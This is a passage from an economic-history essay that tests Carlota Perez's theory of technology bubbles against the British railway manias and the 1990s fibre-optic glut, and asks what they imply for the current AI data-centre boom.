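The crash of 2000 is a problem for the second argument because little reform followed. Perez replies that the crash did too little damage to force reform. Most of the losses stayed within the Nasdaq, and low interest rates cut the recession short. New markets in China and the former Soviet countries also kept demand up. The scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom led to a law on how companies are run, but not to reform of finance. Speculation soon revived in housing and financial products, then collapsed in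 2007–08. Perez treats both episodes as one "double bubble" whose two collapses together correspond to the crash of 1929.

### Which bubbles are worth having?

Perez does not think all bubbles are useful. She distinguishes technology bubbles, in which early successes attract money, from easy-credit bubbles, in which people with too much money look for something to buy. The housing boom was mostly an easy-credit bubble, so of the two booms in her double bubble, only the internet mania funded much experimentation with new technology.

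William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist who praised Perez's book, makes a similar distinction but pays more attention to who bears the losses. In *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012), he argues that innovation depends on trial and error, much of which looks wasteful at the time, and that speculators will fund more of it than careful investors would. He considers a bubble productive if the money goes into a technology that could transform the economy and comes mainly through the stock market. The source of the money matters because a collapse in share prices makes shareholders poorer, while bad bank loans on the same scale may lead banks to stop lending to everyone else. He also stresses that the US government had funded much of the research behind computing and the internet long before speculators arrived.

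By Janeway's test, the AI boom looks less safe than it did a few years ago. The technology clearly qualifies, but debt now pays for about a third of the capital spending.

Hobart and Huber sort bubbles by what investors believe. In an "inflection bubble", investors expect the future to be very different from the past. Amazon's early backers, for example, were betting on a shop with unlimited shelf space, which no physical bookshop could offer. In a "mean-reversion bubble", such as the one in subprime mortgages, investors expect a familiar pattern to continue and chase slightly better returns. Hobart and Huber think inflection bubbles do less harm and more lasting good.

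To illustrate their coordination argument, suppose an online shop would make $5 million if enough households had internet access and lose $3 million if they didn't. Its founders should go ahead if they think the chance of success, *p*, is above 37.5 per cent, the point where 5*p* = 3(1 − *p*). Suppose an internet provider faces the same gains and losses, depending on whether enough shops open. If each side puts the chance at 30 per cent, neither builds. If a mania raises both estimates to 50 per cent, both build, and their optimism turns out to be justified.

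The same calculation applies in a crash. If confidence drops back to 30 per cent, businesses that would have supported each other stop investing together, and they won't necessarily start again just because capacity is cheap.

Competition during the boom can also have lasting effects. Stratechery gives the example of Microsoft, which saw the browser company Netscape as a serious threat and rushed to improve its own browser. In 1999 Microsoft added a way for a web page to fetch new data without reloading. This later made it possible to do office work in a browser, which weakened Microsoft's hold on computer software.

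The two kinds of bubble are much harder to tell apart in advance. Almost every boom attracts people who say the future will be different, and some of them are wrong. Meta's virtual-reality division took in $10.8 billion and spent $83.2 billion between late 2020 and autumn 2025. Thompson wonders whether many start-ups, funded by a bubble, would have invented more than one big company did. They might equally have lost the same money on a product few people wanted. Hobart told Thompson that the book was an "exhortation", meant to get people to quit their jobs and try something ambitious, so it isn't a neutral test of whether bubbles work.

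Gisler and Sornette use the Apollo programme as the main case in their argument about shared enthusiasm. They argue that a small group of supporters started the enthusiasm, which then grew by itself until people were prepared to explore almost regardless of the results. The programme employed 400,000 people at its peak, drew on 20,000 companies and cost between $21.8 billion and $25 billion at the time. The last moon landing was in 1972, only three years after the first.

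Apollo is a good example of unusual risk-taking but a strange defence of financial bubbles, since taxpayers paid for it. Kennedy worried about the cost and twice proposed going to the moon jointly with the Soviet Union. The programme arguably shows that a government with a clear goal can be just as bold without speculators. Gisler and Sornette's other examples are British railways in the 1840s, the Human Genome Project, the cloning of Dolly the sheep and the internet boom. All five, including Apollo, left something that worked, so we can't learn from them how often collective enthusiasm produces nothing useful.

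### Does Perez's pattern hold up?

Bertrand Roehner of the University of Paris 7 liked Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), but thought its main statistical problem was that five cases are too few to test a theory with more than about five adjustable parts (Roehner, 2003). Most of Perez's evidence was also descriptive. Roehner suggested collecting examples of many smaller revolutions within single industries, such as nylon or jet aircraft. Perez accepts that the work is unfinished and describes her results as tentative.

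Some of the pattern could be luck. In Perez's table, the crashes come between 15 and 37 years after each revolution begins, a window of 22 years. If crashes happened at random, once a decade on average, the chance of at least one in that window would be 1 − e^(−2.2), or 89 per cent, and the chance of this happening in all five revolutions would be 56 per cent. But Perez counts only crashes that follow heavy speculation in the new technologies. If those came once every 20 years on average, the chance for all five would fall to 13 per cent. Luck is therefore a less likely explanation if her definition is strict, but she has some freedom in applying it. For instance, she treats the collapses of 1983 and 1987 as minor forerunners of the one in 2000.

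Her dates are flexible too. In 2017 she wrote that a turning point could last "from two to thirteen years or more", while strategy+business' *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age?* gives her range as two to 17 years. People using similar ideas also disagree about which phase the information revolution has reached. Roehner thought it had already reached synergy by January 2003. An article in American Affairs treats that wave of growth as exhausted. Perez still placed it at the threshold of its golden age in 2024. By 2026 the revolution was 55 years old, and on her usual timetable it should be almost over.

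Followers of the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev look for long upswings and downswings in economic growth. Perez has moved away from that approach. She studies how technologies and ways of organising work spread through society, and she allows one revolution to overlap with the next. This is reasonable, since a technology can spread quickly while wars or bad policy hold growth back, but it also means that growth figures can't prove her dates wrong.

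The dispute over what happened after 2000 is partly about what "deployment" means. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes the argument that deployment has already happened, because Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Facebook spent the following years reinvesting their own profits in better products and larger markets. This is almost exactly how Perez describes production capital. She disagrees that deployment has happened, because she expects a golden age to be green and to spread its benefits widely.

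Both sides could be right about the facts, since digital technology did spread after 2000 and the reforms Perez wanted mostly didn't happen. That spread matters more than whether the period counts as a golden age when judging whether a crash speeds up innovation. And if technology can spread this far without the reforms, it doesn't need the main thing a crash is supposed to achieve in Perez's theory.

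Perez's predictions have also been slow to come true. In 2009 she wrote that there could be "little doubt" that the second crash was likely to bring the missing reforms, although she warned that finance would resist. In 2022 she published an explanation of the delay. According to the *Articles and Blogs* page of her website, three of her reasons come from the nature of the information revolution and three from its circumstances, chiefly China and a global financial system that had become disconnected from the real economy.

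Perez's defenders see a delay as compatible with the theory. The economist W. Brian Arthur wrote in 2002 that, if her account was right, the information revolution was only partway through and its golden age was still to come. Perez warns against treating the sequence as mechanical, because politics, wars and the technology make each case different. That caution is sensible as history, but it makes the theory hard to test as a forecast, because prosperity after a crash confirms it while stagnation can be put down to governments failing to act. A revolution that spread widely without a crash would be clear evidence against her, but she has only five revolutions to draw on and decides which crashes count.

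*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) describes a larger sample, Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. About 200 had booms that required physical construction, and three in four of those booms ended in a bust, with share prices down by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak. Busts are therefore common, as Perez would expect, but roughly 50 of the construction booms didn't end in one. These exceptions don't refute her, because a boom in one technology isn't a whole revolution, but they make it hard to argue that a large build-out must end in a crash.

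A crash also doesn't guarantee that a technology will recover. American nuclear power, one of the busts in the study, never had a deployment period like that of the railways. In a 2026 article about robots, quoted on Carlota Perez's website, Lü Peng concludes from Perez's theory that the bursting of the bubble is "an endpoint" for a technology that never becomes good enough to be viable.

### Where does Perez place AI?

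In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) calls AI a major development within the digital revolution rather than a new technological revolution, because it depends on the internet, which in turn depends on powerful microprocessors. She had given Wladawsky-Berger (2025) the same answer some years earlier. In her view, a single "revolutionary technology" can transform many industries without itself being a revolution.

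Perez compares AI to plastics in the 1930s. Synthetic materials entered almost every industry, replaced natural materials and ruined some countries that exported the natural ones, but they were part of the age of oil and mass production. Electricity looked like a revolution too, but it needed cheap steel for its equipment and long-distance cables. AI could also be a forerunner, as early computers were in the 1950s. Perez imagines that a sixth revolution might combine it with biotechnology and new materials.

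Her view of an AI crash is therefore less obvious than it seems. Plastics spread during a revolution whose great crash had already come in 1929, and she doesn't claim that they needed another. By the same reasoning, the crashes of 2000 and 2008 should have been enough for AI. But she told the Financial Times columnist John Thornhill in August 2025 that she had seen no golden age without a crash. The Irish Times reprinted his column as *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025).

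The two positions are compatible if the digital revolution is still stuck at its turning point. An AI crash would then be another chance to obtain the reforms that the two earlier crashes failed to produce. But those failures give little reason to expect a third crash to succeed. Her remark also describes five past cases, which doesn't establish that AI needs a crash to spread.

Perez seems to have said little publicly about AI since then. The latest entry on her website's *Interviews and Podcasts* page is an interview from October 2025, Lebdioui (2025), and the site's 2026 press entries are pieces by other people that cite her. According to that interview, she is working on a sequel about how governments, businesses and civil society bring about golden ages.

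Her most specific objection to the AI build-out is that data centres only add production capacity. She told Transformer, for *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, that true infrastructure gives producers access to far more customers, as canals, railways and the telegraph did. Bubbles help because they pay for the whole network before any part of it can make a profit. She compared AI data centres to "very expensive steel plants or hydroelectric plants". Their output reaches customers over the existing internet.

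If she is right, AI doesn't need a bubble for the reason railways did. A data centre can earn money before anyone builds the next one, and many already do. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Revenue would have to grow 64 per cent a year to cover those that companies have committed to for the next two years, so an overbuild is still possible. But steady investment could have produced working data centres, even though it might not have produced a working national railway network.

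Thompson, by contrast, calls electricity generation an ideal example of the kind of infrastructure Perez describes. Perez's comparison with hydroelectric plants suggests that she would disagree and count only the grid.

Even in Perez's theory, production capacity can matter a great deal to later innovators. The revolution she dates to the 1870s depended on cheap steel, and making it required expensive steel plants. If surplus data centres made AI much cheaper for long enough, other industries could benefit in the same way.

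## What did the railway manias leave behind?

Perez's argument about networks fits railways better than data centres. Britain had three railway manias in about thirty years, and each left it with a much larger network. Investors in the 1830s mania eventually did well, but the 1840s mania ruined many investors and the 1860s mania ended in two crashes within a year. Comparing the three helps to show whether investors had to lose money for the network to grow.

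### The mania of the 1840s

A British railway company needed an act of Parliament before it could build, because only an act could force landowners to sell. The mileage that Parliament authorised each year is therefore a good guide to investors' enthusiasm. Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) traces its rise from 91 miles in 1843 to 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. It fell to 1,354 in 1847 and to eight in 1850.

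The best-known index of railway shares fell 64 per cent, from 167.9 in the summer of 1845 to 60.5 by the end of 1849. Most of the building came after prices started to fall, because investors paid for railway shares in instalments and owed the rest whenever the company asked for it. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) cites estimates that railway construction rose from 5.7 per cent of GDP in 1846 to 6.7 per cent in 1847, then fell to 4.7 per cent. At its peak, construction cost about £44 million a year, when the national government's budget was about £50 million.

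Even in 1850, railway companies were investing more than in any year before 1845. Odlyzko writes that shareholders had lost their enthusiasm by then, but preferred a small return on finished lines to nothing on abandoned ones.

Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, gives these figures for the whole industry:

| Year | Revenue per mile | Construction cost per mile | Miles in service |
|---|---|---|---|
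| 1844 | £3,280 | £35,700 | 2,240 |
| 1845 | £3,470 | £35,000 | 2,536 |
| 1846 | £3,300 | £31,800 | 3,142 |
| 1847 | £2,870 | £31,700 | 3,945 |
| 1848 | £2,560 | £34,200 | 5,127 |
| 1849 | £2,100 | £35,200 | 5,996 |
| 1850 | £2,080 | £35,200 | 6,621 |
| 1851 | £2,220 | £35,100 | 6,890 |

Parliament authorised about 9,400 miles of railway between 1844 and 1847, but the network grew by only 4,650 miles between 1844 and 1851, so companies abandoned or postponed roughly half of the authorised mileage. The table shows revenue per mile falling by 40 per cent between 1845 and 1850, which may exaggerate the decline. Official returns reproduced by Campbell and Turner imply a fall from about £2,650 to £1,970, or 26 per cent.

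Promoters had told investors that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. The lines cost 50 to 100 per cent more, and most seem to have brought in between £1,000 and £1,500. The East Anglian Railway was an extreme case. Its promoters planned to spend £8,786 a mile and take in £1,070 a year, but it spent £18,342 and was still taking in only £687 in 1855.

Many historians have blamed fraud, particularly by George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, who falsified accounts and stole from his shareholders. Odlyzko thinks fraud mostly hid the losses for a while. Construction stayed expensive after the crash, even though professional accountants were then auditing the companies, and profits also collapsed at railways with honest managers.

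### Why did the lines stay open?

The new railways were bad investments, but closing them would have made things worse. In Campbell and Turner's sample, new companies took in an average of £1,565 a mile in 1850 and spent £874 on running the railway, which left £691. According to Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010), investors at the time wanted at least 4 per cent on shares that carried some risk. On a mile that had cost £35,000 to build, that comes to £1,400 a year. Revenue was therefore about 30 per cent too low to justify building the line, but almost 80 per cent above the cost of running it. Only six new companies in the sample had usable accounts, so these figures are rough. The twelve older companies with accounts had an even wider margin over their running costs.

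Passengers gained from lower fares. Between 1843 and 1850, the older companies' average first-class fare fell from 2.6 to 2.2 pence a mile and their third-class fare from 1.2 to 0.9 pence. Competition was probably one reason, though an 1844 act also required railways to run at least one train a day at a penny a mile.

Campbell and Turner measured competition by using old timetables to find the shortest route between every pair of stations. They then removed each stretch of line in turn to see whether passengers could go another way. In 1843, 67 per cent of stretches had no alternative. By 1850, this was true of only 18 per cent of the same stretches. For journeys under ten miles, the alternative was usually far too long to be useful, so competition mostly helped long-distance passengers.

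People who previously had no railway nearby probably gained more. Of 694 census districts, the number with a station rose from 188 in 1843 to 426 in 1850. The newly connected districts had 6.2 million residents. Passengers made 67 million journeys in 1850, up from 24 million in 1842.

Hardly any of this involved a bankrupt owner or a cheap resale. British railways almost never went bankrupt before 1866, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024). Parliament had let companies borrow only about a quarter of their capital, so a railway with poor profits could usually cut its dividend instead of defaulting. Parliament also wanted the lines to open and stay open, because it had forced people to give up land for them.

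The subsidy came from shareholders who kept ownership of their railways and put up with low returns. Ordinary shares paid an average dividend of 1.83 per cent in 1850, when investors had hoped for 10 per cent. To pay 4 per cent, the railways would have needed another £3.3 million a year, or about a quarter of their revenue. By 1858 the average dividend had risen to only 3.06 per cent. Passengers and businesses didn't receive all of the subsidy, because some of it had gone on expensive land and duplicate track.

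### Did investors have to lose money?

The mania of the 1830s also looked like a failure for years. In the excitement of 1835 and 1836, investors committed themselves to spending more than 8 per cent of GDP on railways. Share prices then collapsed, but the building continued through financial panics and a depression, and took about 2 per cent of GDP in both 1838 and 1839. In January 1840, Odlyzko calculates, shareholders had put £18.0 million into a large group of lines that the stock market valued at £14.9 million. (He leaves out the three big lines with the best routes.)

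Once the trains were running, the shareholders did well. By the end of 1843, someone who had bought one original share in the London and South Western Railway and taken up every later offer of new shares had invested £95.50 and owned shares worth £172. Average dividends on the established railways rose from 4.3 per cent in early 1843 to 7.3 per cent in July 1847, while government bonds paid about 3 per cent.

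Britain got its first main lines from a speculative rush that paid off for investors. Share prices rose and crashed as they do in a bubble, but later earnings justified the investment, so it wasn't a bubble by the definition used here. Investors could hardly have known this in 1840, when many of their shares were worth less than they had paid in. Its success also encouraged the next mania, because people in 1845 remembered that the sceptics of the 1830s had been wrong.

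After the losses of the 1840s, Odlyzko writes, "Everybody wanted railways. Nobody wanted to invest in railways." Investors would still buy railway bonds, and preference shares, which are paid dividends before ordinary shares. Parliament limited how much companies could raise this way, but building contractors, lawyers and financiers got around the rules and hid the growing debt.

Between 1860 and 1870 the network grew from about 10,000 to 15,000 miles. The financial firm Overend, Gurney collapsed in May 1866, and railway shares crashed again in 1867, when investors realised how many problems the big railways had concealed. Odlyzko calls the result "a large, but inefficient, expansion of the rail network". It came in the middle of what Perez calls the Victorian boom, when her theory suggests investment should have been steadier.

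Judging by the 1860s, a crash can make the next phase of building harder to finance. Investors who had lost money on ordinary railway shares avoided them for more than a decade, and those who still wanted to build turned to riskier methods.

The 1850s are the nearest Britain came to steady railway investment. The network grew by about 380 miles a year, from 6,621 miles in 1850 to 10,433 in 1860, according to *The Railway Mania of the 1860s*. Had it grown at that pace from 1844, it would have reached its 1850 mileage about five and a half years later than it did. This estimate is rough, because some of the building in the 1850s probably completed plans from the mania, while recent losses may have held other projects back. But it suggests that the mania of the 1840s brought part of the network forward by several years.

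The crash looks worse when compared with a boom that continued, at least in miles of railway. Parliament had authorised about 11,500 miles in Britain by the end of 1852, but only 6,805 were open in 1853, and the network didn't reach 11,500 until the 1860s. But many of the missing lines would have been poor ones.

### Could planners have built a better network?

In his 2009 book *The World's First Railway System*, the economist Mark Casson designed a 13,000-mile network that he argues would have provided a service equivalent to the roughly 20,000 miles of railway Britain had in 1914. It would have used 35 per cent less track but cost only about 25 per cent less to build, because some places would have needed bigger facilities. Railway investment up to 1913 came to about 60 per cent of a year's GDP, so the saving would have been worth about 15 per cent of GDP.

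Casson designed his network for the traffic of 1914, which he estimated with gravity models. These models predict how many people travel between two places from their sizes and the distance between them. From mid-1844 to mid-1845, the Railway Department of the government's Board of Trade reviewed railway proposals before Parliament considered them. Casson thinks Britain could have avoided most of the waste if the government had kept and strengthened this role.

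Some Victorian experts made similar estimates of the waste. In 1853 Robert Stephenson, the most eminent railway engineer of the period, put it at 14 to 18 per cent of construction costs, and he later raised his figure to about 25 per cent. Even on the higher estimate, about three-quarters of the money went into a usable network, although railway shares had lost almost two-thirds of their peak value.

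Odlyzko (2016), in *The early British railway system, the Casson counterfactual*, accepts Casson's design but thinks planners in the 1840s would probably have built something worse than the real network. Most of the money was in local traffic, but almost everyone then believed that a railway's main job was to connect big cities by the straightest possible route, even if it missed the towns in between. The promoters of the Manchester and Leeds Railway expected an average journey of 31 miles, but the average in 1843 was 14. Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister, keenly supported direct lines, and the Railway Department had praised one of the most prominent.

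People also expected traffic on a new line to stop growing after a year or two. Odlyzko has found no railway prospectus from before 1850 that forecast continuing growth. In 1849 The Times predicted that traffic would almost double by 1875, and a leading financial analyst dismissed the idea as "visionary". Railway revenue had doubled by 1857. Officials who shared these beliefs could not have planned for 1914, and the department employed no railway engineers.

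The engineer John Hawkshaw said at a meeting in 1852 that government planners would have imposed "rigid unbending straight lines". Most of the leading railway engineers were there, and none seems to have disagreed.

Odlyzko argues convincingly against relying on this department. He offers less in defence of the mania, since investors made the same mistakes as everyone else. He points out that people who understood demand correctly would have avoided both the financial disaster and the wasteful lines.

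Belgium got useful railways early without relying on a mania among private investors. Its government planned and built the first lines itself, and by the early 1840s the country had 345 miles of railway, more than any other relative to its area or population. Odlyzko would like someone to study how efficient that network was, as Casson did for Britain's.

### Why did profitable railways join in?

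Established railways built most of the new track, although they already had profitable lines to protect. Campbell and Turner compare the railways' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side makes the choice that is best for itself and both end up worse off.

Suppose two railways each earn £100,000 a year. Either can build a branch that loses £20,000 a year on its own traffic but takes £30,000 of profit from the other railway. If only one builds, it earns £110,000 and its rival earns £70,000. If both build, they take the same amount from each other and earn £80,000 each. Each railway earns more by building, whatever the other does, but both earn less than if neither had built.

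Campbell and Turner tested this explanation by working out how much competition the established companies would have faced in 1850 if they had acted differently. If other companies had built the new lines, and the established companies had neither merged nor expanded, the established companies would have been free of outside competition on an average of 46 per cent of their routes. The figure would have been 55 per cent with mergers alone, and the actual figure, with both mergers and expansion, was 66 per cent. The companies that faced the greatest threat also expanded the most.

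McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, replies that the established railways began the expansion themselves in 1843 and 1844. They paid for it by offering new shares to their existing shareholders. Those shareholders' high returns depended heavily on these offers, which helps explain why they supported the expansion and why other investors rushed into new projects. The new lines turned out to be unprofitable, and McCartney calls the strategy "a major managerial failure".

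The timing McCartney describes casts doubt on the idea that these companies were only defending themselves. Campbell and Turner show that expansion protected routes, but a protected route still has to earn enough to justify the cost. They cite an estimate that in 1850 the York and North Midland Railway earned 10.1 per cent on its older network and lost 0.3 per cent on the part it had added during the mania. Such figures can't settle the dispute, because an unprofitable branch may have kept a rival away from a profitable main line.

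The established companies probably both helped start the race and had good reason to stay in it. If so, better demand forecasts would have prevented only some of the overbuilding, since a company might knowingly build a bad line to stop a rival from building it.

### What did railways do for growth?

Economic historians have several ways of estimating what railways were worth. The oldest is the social saving, which Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, describes as a measure of how much society gains from a technological improvement. For railways, it is the extra cost of moving the same traffic by the next best means:

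social saving = (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *q*

Here *p*₀ is the cost per unit without railways, *p*₁ is the cost per unit by rail, and *q* is the amount railways carried. If railways carried 100 tons at £1 a ton and canals would have charged £3 a ton, the social saving is £200. This overstates customers' loss without railways if they would have sent less at the higher price. If customers would have sent only 40 tons by canal, and demand fell in a straight line as the price rose, they would have lost £140.

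Robert Fogel used this method in 1964 to estimate what the United States would have lost in 1890 without railways. He put the loss at about 2.7 per cent of national output, much of it from farmland he assumed people would have abandoned. The loss was smaller than most people had expected, because canals could have replaced railways in many places.

Gary Hawke applied the method to England and Wales. In *Time is money*, Leunig (2006) cut Hawke's estimate for passengers by two-thirds, using better figures for coach costs and evidence that third-class passengers would otherwise have walked. He also valued the time passengers saved. By 1912, savings in time and fares together came to 14 per cent of national income. Consumer surplus, which allows for journeys people would not have made at the higher cost, was 6 per cent. Leunig attributed about a sixth of the economy's productivity growth between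 1843 and 1912 to railways.

The time savings were small at first, so opening a line five years early in the 1840s brought five years of small benefits. The much larger benefits of 1912 would have come anyway. Early building would have been worth more if it also made later traffic grow faster.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, dealt with a different problem. A new line can help a farmer a hundred miles away by opening up a route to a distant city, so comparing places that have a railway with places that don't misses part of the effect. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of American counties and used it to measure each county's "market access". In simplified form, this is

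*MA*ᵢ = Σⱼ *N*ⱼ / *c*ᵢⱼ^*θ*

where *N*ⱼ is the population of county *j*, *c*ᵢⱼ is a measure of the cost of trading with it from county *i*, and *θ* reflects how sharply trade falls as that cost rises. A county has good market access if it can reach many people cheaply.

Donaldson and Hornbeck found that farmland gained more value between 1870 and 1890 where market access improved more. By recalculating market access without railways, they estimated that farmland in 1890 would have been worth 60 per cent less, and that new canals or better roads could have made up for little of the loss. For the economy as a whole, the loss comes to about 3.2 per cent, not much more than Fogel's estimate.

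The much larger estimate in *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) comes from manufacturing. In the average county, manufacturers spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. Hornbeck and Rotemberg take this as a sign that factories were too small, perhaps because their owners couldn't borrow enough or had too little competition. When railways brought more customers, manufacturers expanded, and each extra dollar they spent produced more than a dollar of output.

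They estimate that without railways, but with the same population, US productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 per cent lower, in addition to Fogel's 2.7 per cent. Productivity here means the total value of output minus the cost of producing it. If the population had instead been smaller without railways, so that workers were as well off as before, the loss would have been 27 per cent, though much of that reflects a smaller economy. Both figures assume that the gap between revenue and cost came from real inefficiency and not from costs that the census missed.

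Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the social return on American railway capital was 48 per cent a year and that the railways kept only 7 per cent of it, a private return of about 3.4 per cent a year. This gap between social and private returns is much wider than the one Morck describes for corporate research, and it is good evidence that private investors can have too little reason to build railways.

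All of these studies compare a country that has railways with the same country without any, so they don't show that the lines added in a mania were worth 48 per cent a year. They don't compare the actual path to the 1890 network with a slower one, so we can't use them to work out what America gained from its railway booms, including the one that ended in the panic of 1873. They also don't value each additional line. If Casson is right, Britain could have done without 7,000 of its 20,000 miles and lost almost nothing, however valuable the rest were.

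The figures for 1850 allow a rough test of the British lines. A new mile earned a profit of £691 a year but needed to earn £1,400, so its benefits to other people had to be worth at least £709 a year to make up the difference. Customers paid £1,565 a mile, so for every pound they spent, they had to gain about 45 pence beyond what they paid.

By 1912 British railways as a whole would have passed the test easily, because Leunig's estimate of the consumer surplus for passengers alone was larger than the industry's entire revenue. It is much harder to say whether they would have passed in 1850. A line to a town that had never had a railway may well have passed, but a line that mostly took passengers from a rival's trains probably didn't.

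## Did surplus fibre build the later internet?

In the late 1990s, American telecom companies buried fibre-optic cable between the same big cities, often along old railway routes. Within a few years, many were bankrupt and the price of sending data had collapsed. In the popular account, which Kshirsagar gives in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, investors lost their money but their fibre let an internet economy flourish, including online shops, streaming and cloud computing (renting computers over the internet).

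A video watched at home travels from a server across a long-distance network, then along a local line to the house. The boom overbuilt long-distance networks far more than anything else, so the popular account depends on how much long-distance capacity was limiting the internet's growth.

### Why did companies lay so much fibre?

Many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every three months or so, or growing at least tenfold a year. Laser Focus World traces the belief to a February 1997 press release from WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks. The US Department of Commerce made a similar claim in 1998, using figures that came partly from WorldCom. Traffic may have grown that fast in 1995 and 1996, as the web spread, but after that it only doubled each year.

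WorldCom claimed faster growth than its own figures showed. In May 2000 Mike O'Dell, chief scientist of its internet division UUNET, claimed steady growth of tenfold a year, but his slides showed UUNET's American network growing sevenfold. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) extrapolated the tenfold rate back to mid-1994 and found that it implied UUNET then had the equivalent of about five miles of high-capacity line, absurdly little for a national network.

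Odlyzko thinks people also mistakenly applied the internet's supposed growth rate to long-distance networks as a whole. At the end of 1997, the internet took up only a tenth of their bandwidth. The last column of this table shows his growth rates projected over four years, with total bandwidth in 1997 set at 100.

| Type of traffic | Bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Bandwidth, end of 2001 |
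|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Private business data lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | – | 399 |

Demand did grow about fourfold. If the internet had grown tenfold every year, the total would have passed 100,000.

Over the same four years, companies increased the length of long-distance fibre fivefold. Better equipment, which sends many colours of light through a strand at once, let each strand carry a hundred times as much data. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold. That would have been too little for the internet WorldCom described, but it was 125 times the growth in actual demand.

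Network builders could raise money easily. Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil* quotes two Columbia University researchers who thought the Telecommunications Act of 1996 had released "a torrent of inexpensive capital" by making regulation more predictable. Level 3, one of the new network builders, was spending about $110 million a week, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). So many companies dug up the streets of Washington, D.C., that the mayor temporarily halted new trenching.

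Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, puts US investment in the telecom bubble at $150 billion, or 1.5 per cent of a year's GDP. About $100 billion of it went into long-distance fibre, which he calls a waste except for some indirect benefits. He estimates that the British railway mania of the 1840s cost about 40 per cent of GDP, so the telecom bubble was much smaller relative to the economy.

Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, disputes that companies built too much. He counted route miles, which measure a network's length regardless of how many strands run along it. National networks grew from 104,444 route miles in 1996 to 396,125 in 2001, but the mileage their operators owned only doubled, to 210,516. They obtained the rest through leases or swaps, so several companies could count the same trench.

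In Hogendorn's view, companies leased too much fibre but did not build too much. The market in 2001 was as competitive as one with 15 companies of equal size if leased miles are included, but only as competitive as one with eight if they are not. Leasing also made it easier to leave the market, because a company could give up leased fibre, unlike the bankrupt railways Hadley described. One Florida firm did this when it shrank from 11,500 route miles to 1,244 in a year.

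Figures in Dunay's *Identity Crisis* (2000), which include a forecast for 2000, imply about 140,000 miles of new routes from 1998 to 2000. Hogendorn's data show 84,000 owned miles for those years, or 221,000 including leases. Dunay's total falls between the two, so it may count some trenches twice.

The doubling of trenches that Hogendorn reports is compatible with the fivefold growth in fibre that Odlyzko reports, because companies put many strands of fibre in each trench. Laser Focus World explains that fibre was a small part of the cost of a new route. Getting permission and digging cost far more, so it made sense to lay cables with as many as 432 strands and leave most of them for later. A spare strand in a busy trench wastes far less money than an unneeded second trench, and Hogendorn's figures suggest that there were fewer unneeded trenches than talk of a fibre glut implied.

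### How much of the fibre was in use?

Dark fibre is optical cable that carries no traffic. Around the end of 2002, the research firm TeleGeography estimated that only a tenth of long-distance strands carried traffic, and that companies were using only a tenth of the available channels on those strands. About 1 per cent of potential capacity was therefore in service. Average traffic on all the main US internet networks totalled roughly 300 gigabits per second, while a single strand with good equipment could carry 800.

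Potential capacity is a misleading measure of waste, though, because companies hadn't yet paid for the equipment to use most of it. According to one analyst, they were using 5 to 15 per cent of the internet capacity that was fully equipped. Odlyzko (2003), in *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way*, gives a similar range and argues that such low use is normal, because data traffic is uneven, companies can only add capacity in large steps, and a fast-growing network needs spare capacity. Even the telephone network, whose traffic was much more predictable, used little more than 30 per cent of its capacity on average.

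Undersea cables had less spare capacity because they can power only a limited number of amplifiers. Companies were using 22 per cent of the potential capacity across the Atlantic and 19 per cent across the Pacific, but less than 4 per cent within Asia.

Prices fell quickly. Gerena reports that a high-speed link between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002. Companies had started cutting prices to win customers while they still had money to spend, and the price war helped bankrupt them.

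### What happened to the bankrupt networks?

Three of the largest sales show how little buyers paid.

| Network | Cost to build | Sale price | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360atlantic | About $770 million | $18 million | Columbia Ventures |
| Tyco Global Network | About $3 billion | $130 million | VSNL |
| Global Crossing | Nearly $4 billion, or over $15 billion | $250 million for 61.5% of the shares | ST Telemedia |

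The company 360networks finished its cable between North America, Ireland and Britain in March 2001 and filed for bankruptcy that June. The cable cost $80 million less than its $850 million budget, according to Lightwave's *360networks completes transatlantic fiber optic cable* (2001), though some sources give the budget as the cost. The investment firm Columbia Ventures bought the cable for about 2 per cent of what it had cost.

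The cable cost $10 million a year to run, according to Odlyzko's *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World*. If an owner needs 12 per cent a year on the purchase price, as in the earlier cable example, 360networks had to earn about $102 million a year and Columbia Ventures only $12 million. Columbia Ventures called the business Hibernia Atlantic and cut prices. Network Computing's *CNT Goes Cheap-Sea Diving* (2003) describes a service for copying a company's data across the Atlantic at roughly $10,000 a month, when rivals charged up to five times as much. An analyst quoted there said he had seen many cable systems go bankrupt, but had never before seen a buyer use its low costs to undercut the market.

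Hibernia's partner launched the service with no customers, but the business lasted. It bought other networks and, according to Mission Critical, opened a faster Atlantic cable in 2015. GTT Communications later agreed to buy the company for $590 million, according to Converge Digest. Much of that price was for what Hibernia had added, so it doesn't show the original cable's value. But a cable bought cheaply out of bankruptcy gave a new company its start, much as the theory predicts.

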